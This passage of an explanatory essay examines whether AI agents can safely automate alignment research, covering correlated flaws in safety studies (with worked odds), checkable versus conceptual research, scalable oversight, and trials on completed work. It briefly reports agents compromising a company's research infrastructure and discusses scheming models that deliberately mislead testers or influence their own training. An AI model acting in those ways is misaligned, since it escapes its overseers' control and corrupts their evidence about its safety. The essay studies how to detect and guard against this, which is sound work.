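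Physicists eventually gave up the aether, after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Science has usually recovered from bad judgement in this way, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on it. If an assessment is too optimistic, the company may deploy a misaligned model and might discover the error only through a catastrophe.

This applies most clearly to models that could do irreversible harm. With less capable models, companies can recover from failures. OpenAI, for example, restricted its agents after they compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. But from incidents like this, people mainly learn about models that are too weak to prevent the recovery.

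### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent would think the model looks very safe, but if the theory is false, all ten stop being good evidence.

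Invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose a study passes a safe model with a probability of 0.8 and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.4. A pass is then twice as likely if the model is safe, so it favours safety by 2 to 1. Ten independent passes favour safety by much more:

`0.8¹⁰ / 0.4¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024`

Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

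Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every model passes every study. The ratio becomes:

`(0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1) = 0.1966 / 0.1001 ≈ 2`

The model now has about a 34% chance of being unsafe. Together, the ten studies provide about as much evidence as one study without the flaw. An unsafe model hardly ever passes ten working studies, so if one passes all ten, the assumption is almost certainly false.

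The next table gives the odds in favour of safety when a model passes every study.

| Number of studies | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 11.8 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

If there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw, the evidence is strongest after four passes. Each further pass makes it more likely that the studies would pass anything.

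In the same example, nine passes and one failure would be much stronger evidence of safety than ten passes. The failure proves that the studies can fail a model, so the shared assumption must be true, and the odds in favour of safety are 2⁹ × 0.2/0.6, or about 171 to 1. This result depends on the flaw making failure impossible. If flawed studies passed 95% of models instead of all of them, nine passes and one failure would favour safety by about 8 to 1, which is still higher than the 2.6 to 1 for ten passes.

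Gunn and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. In a fair line-up, a witness identifies a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues note a similar rule in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict.

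Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) had already stated a general version of the problem in *Probing the Improbable*. A probability is suspect when it is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. In the invented example, the 0.1% risk is a hundred times smaller than the 10% chance that the assumption is false. They applied the principle to the estimated risk of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

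Adding studies with different assumptions helps far more than adding studies of the same kind. Suppose the ten studies fall into two groups of five, and each group relies on its own assumption, which has an independent 10% chance of being false. Ten passes then favour safety by 13 to 1. If each study relies on a separate assumption, ten passes favour safety by about 324 to 1. But agents may not provide this variety, since copies of one model tend to settle on the same few approaches. Human reviewers can share biases too.

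People also have to notice a shared assumption before they can allow for it. The 10% in the example is made up. In a real assessment, nobody would have counted how often such assumptions turn out to be false. Bowkis and colleagues add that the connections between studies can change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

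### Starting with work that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more hopeful account in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), a year before the first of the agent experiments. He groups research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to see whether a number has gone up. In ordinary science, they have to judge whether an experiment was a good one, how to interpret it and what it predicts. Scientists have a strong record of making these judgements because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and their record in fields such as philosophy and futurism is much weaker.

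Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but the amount of thought behind a piece of work doesn't affect how he classifies it.

Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is ordinary science, with some advantages over biology or physics. Researchers have very good access to the behaviour and internals of the models they study, and they get results at computer speed. Companies should therefore begin by automating work that they can check through experiments or formal methods. They could then have agents do a huge amount of this checkable work to find better ways of checking the rest. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve evaluation, since they can't automate cancer research or business strategy without some way to judge fuzzy work.

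The agent experiments support the beginning of this plan, since agents made quick progress where people could measure it. But the comparison with ordinary science is less reassuring than it looks. The A-Lab also did ordinary science, with plenty of experiments, but outside chemists had to point out its mistakes, and the formal correction came more than two years after the original paper. Ordinary science works partly because people with different assumptions have time to object, and a company about to release a new model may not wait for them.

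Omissions are also hard to check. When an agent reports a flaw in a safety argument, a researcher can check whether the flaw is real, but there may be nothing to examine when the agent reports that nothing is missing. DENDRAL could guarantee that its lists of molecules were complete, but nobody can list every way a model might be unsafe.

Carlsmith accepts that some conceptual research is necessary, since even the case for trusting the first automated researcher would involve combining different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't take major conceptual advances. If he is right, people might do most of the conceptual work themselves, which would avoid the circularity of using untested agents to judge whether their successors can be trusted. But the ten studies in the example would mislead a human reader as easily as an AI, so human judgement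 at this stage is safer mainly if the first models are weak enough for people to recover from a mistake.

### Who designs the measurements?

Cotton-Barratt's division of alignment work, from November 2026, makes less of it look ready for automation because it puts benchmark design under conceptual research. Designing a benchmark is usually part of doing an experiment, and often the hardest part, but AI companies could easily automate everything else and leave it out. Agents will probably learn to run alignment experiments anyway, since this takes nearly the same skills as improving AI in general. Cotton-Barratt therefore sees little need to speed that up and thinks it is more urgent to specify better what the agents should measure.

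This fits the 2026 experiments, in which people chose every benchmark. It also makes Carlsmith's plan harder to carry out, because someone must decide what counts as success for each round of checkable work.

Cotton-Barratt suggests ways to help automate conceptual research as well, such as collecting training examples and building benchmarks. But marking answers on a benchmark requires some way to recognise a good one, which is the problem the benchmarks are meant to solve. People may be able to mark answers to narrow questions, such as whether an objection is serious, but they would have much more trouble marking an overall verdict on safety.

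Cotton-Barratt uses "direct alignment work" to mean making a particular system safer, for example by having an AI audit the system's training data. In the most ambitious version, a model that already cared about being aligned would help decide how to change itself, applying its full abilities to the problem. But people would first have to be confident that the model was aligned well enough, which is the judgement they were trying to get help with.

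### From scored problems to unscored ones

Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, the problem their agents worked on, would help with research that nobody can score. People would replace the weak teacher. They might label research plans as good or bad, with many mistakes, and the method would use those labels to train a model that judges plans more accurately than they did. The model could then score other agents' work. Anthropic gives the example of improving Claude's ability to scope research projects.

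Nobody could measure whether a method had worked on research plans, because calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, and nobody has a reliable set for research plans. People would have to assume that a method that worked on tasks with known answers also worked on research plans. So far, the agents' methods have not always transferred even between tasks that people can score.

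Another difficulty is that people and models can share errors. In one of the agents' methods, a student that prefers reply A can overrule a teacher that wrongly prefers B. But both may wrongly prefer B, perhaps because the student learned from text by people with the teacher's bias. Suppose the student gives B a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is assumed to be right 60% of the time, also picks B. The combined probability that B is better is 0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 78%, so the method makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

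Automating the scored problems could still help in a simpler way, by giving researchers more time for the unscored ones. Wen and colleagues make this argument too, and it requires much less of the agents. The main condition is that checking the agents' work takes researchers less time than doing it themselves.

Some problems may also become measurable, though perhaps slowly. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour to train. They point out that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. Progress on these failures could fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If nobody has written a benchmark for a failure because it is too new or rare, the agents have no score to improve.

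### Training on easier tasks

People can't train an agent to make good judgements by rewarding it for judgements they like. One alternative is to train it on a related task that they can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then has to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The tasks are similar, and an agent that predicts models well may have learned something about why they behave as they do. But it can learn only from the tests it is given, so training may not help if those tests measure honesty poorly.

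Carlsmith suggests studying how well a model's skills carry over from problems people can grade to harder ones they can't. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success is some evidence that the model will also handle level 3. Carlsmith acknowledges that this doesn't work on a model that deliberately misleads its testers. It could also fail with an honest model if something important changes between levels 2 and 3, and people would have no level 3 grades to show them the failure.

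A good enough theory of how models generalise would let people predict such failures without having to mark answers to the hardest problems. Interpretability might contribute to that theory, but its tools are not yet reliable enough to depend on.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate well alone. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The person may not have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step.

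This works best when the argument is a chain of deductions, since one false step breaks it. In a safety assessment, by contrast, each piece of evidence only changes a probability, and the pieces depend on one another. A judge could evaluate all ten studies in the example correctly, multiply the results as if the studies were independent, and still get 1,024 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine the parts.

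Some of the parts also remain fuzzy, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model with a planted flaw reveals about a large model without one. Dividing the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task split into many pieces and AI systems debating it for them. Checking the work of the first automated alignment researchers would be easier, because they would only have to match the best human experts, and the people checking them could also be experts.

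People also judge research partly by how it was produced. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi, partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a consistent story. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but they have less evidence that an AI agent is. They therefore need to examine its output more strictly, even when it looks like a colleague's.

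### Trials on completed research

A more practical proposal is to test agents, and ways of supervising them, on questions with known answers that the agents haven't seen. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then having physicists who don't know string theory well try to reproduce them with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the meeting notes, drafts and code from a completed project and comparing how well they continue it with how well people did. Both proposals would provide a count of how often supervision fails, which the arguments about automated alignment lack.

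Completed projects are a biased sample of the questions that matter, however. We usually know their answers because an experiment or a proof settled them, so a trial would mostly contain questions that people can settle. Carlsmith suggests ways to bring these trials closer to conceptual research. Philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion, so their verdicts on narrow questions could serve as the correct answers. A model trained only on data from before a certain date could also forecast events that have since happened. These trials would be more relevant, but they still wouldn't include questions like whether the next model is safe.

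Researchers could also plant errors to learn which kinds get past reviewers. In one version, a team prompts an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. As with flaws planted in models, deliberate errors may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so the detection rate would be only a rough guide to how often reviewers catch accidental errors.

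Some engineers recommend handling shared assumptions with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These allow the calculation to be done properly, but only for dependencies people already know about. Bowkis and colleagues also want to test whether agents combine probabilities correctly, using sets of related events with known outcomes.

Their most unusual suggestion is to have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and the score would measure how well it did. People could then read everything the safety assessment depended on. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so if those all depended on the same false theory, the highest-scoring studies would repeat the mistake. Finding it would still take an experiment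 that didn't rely on the theory.
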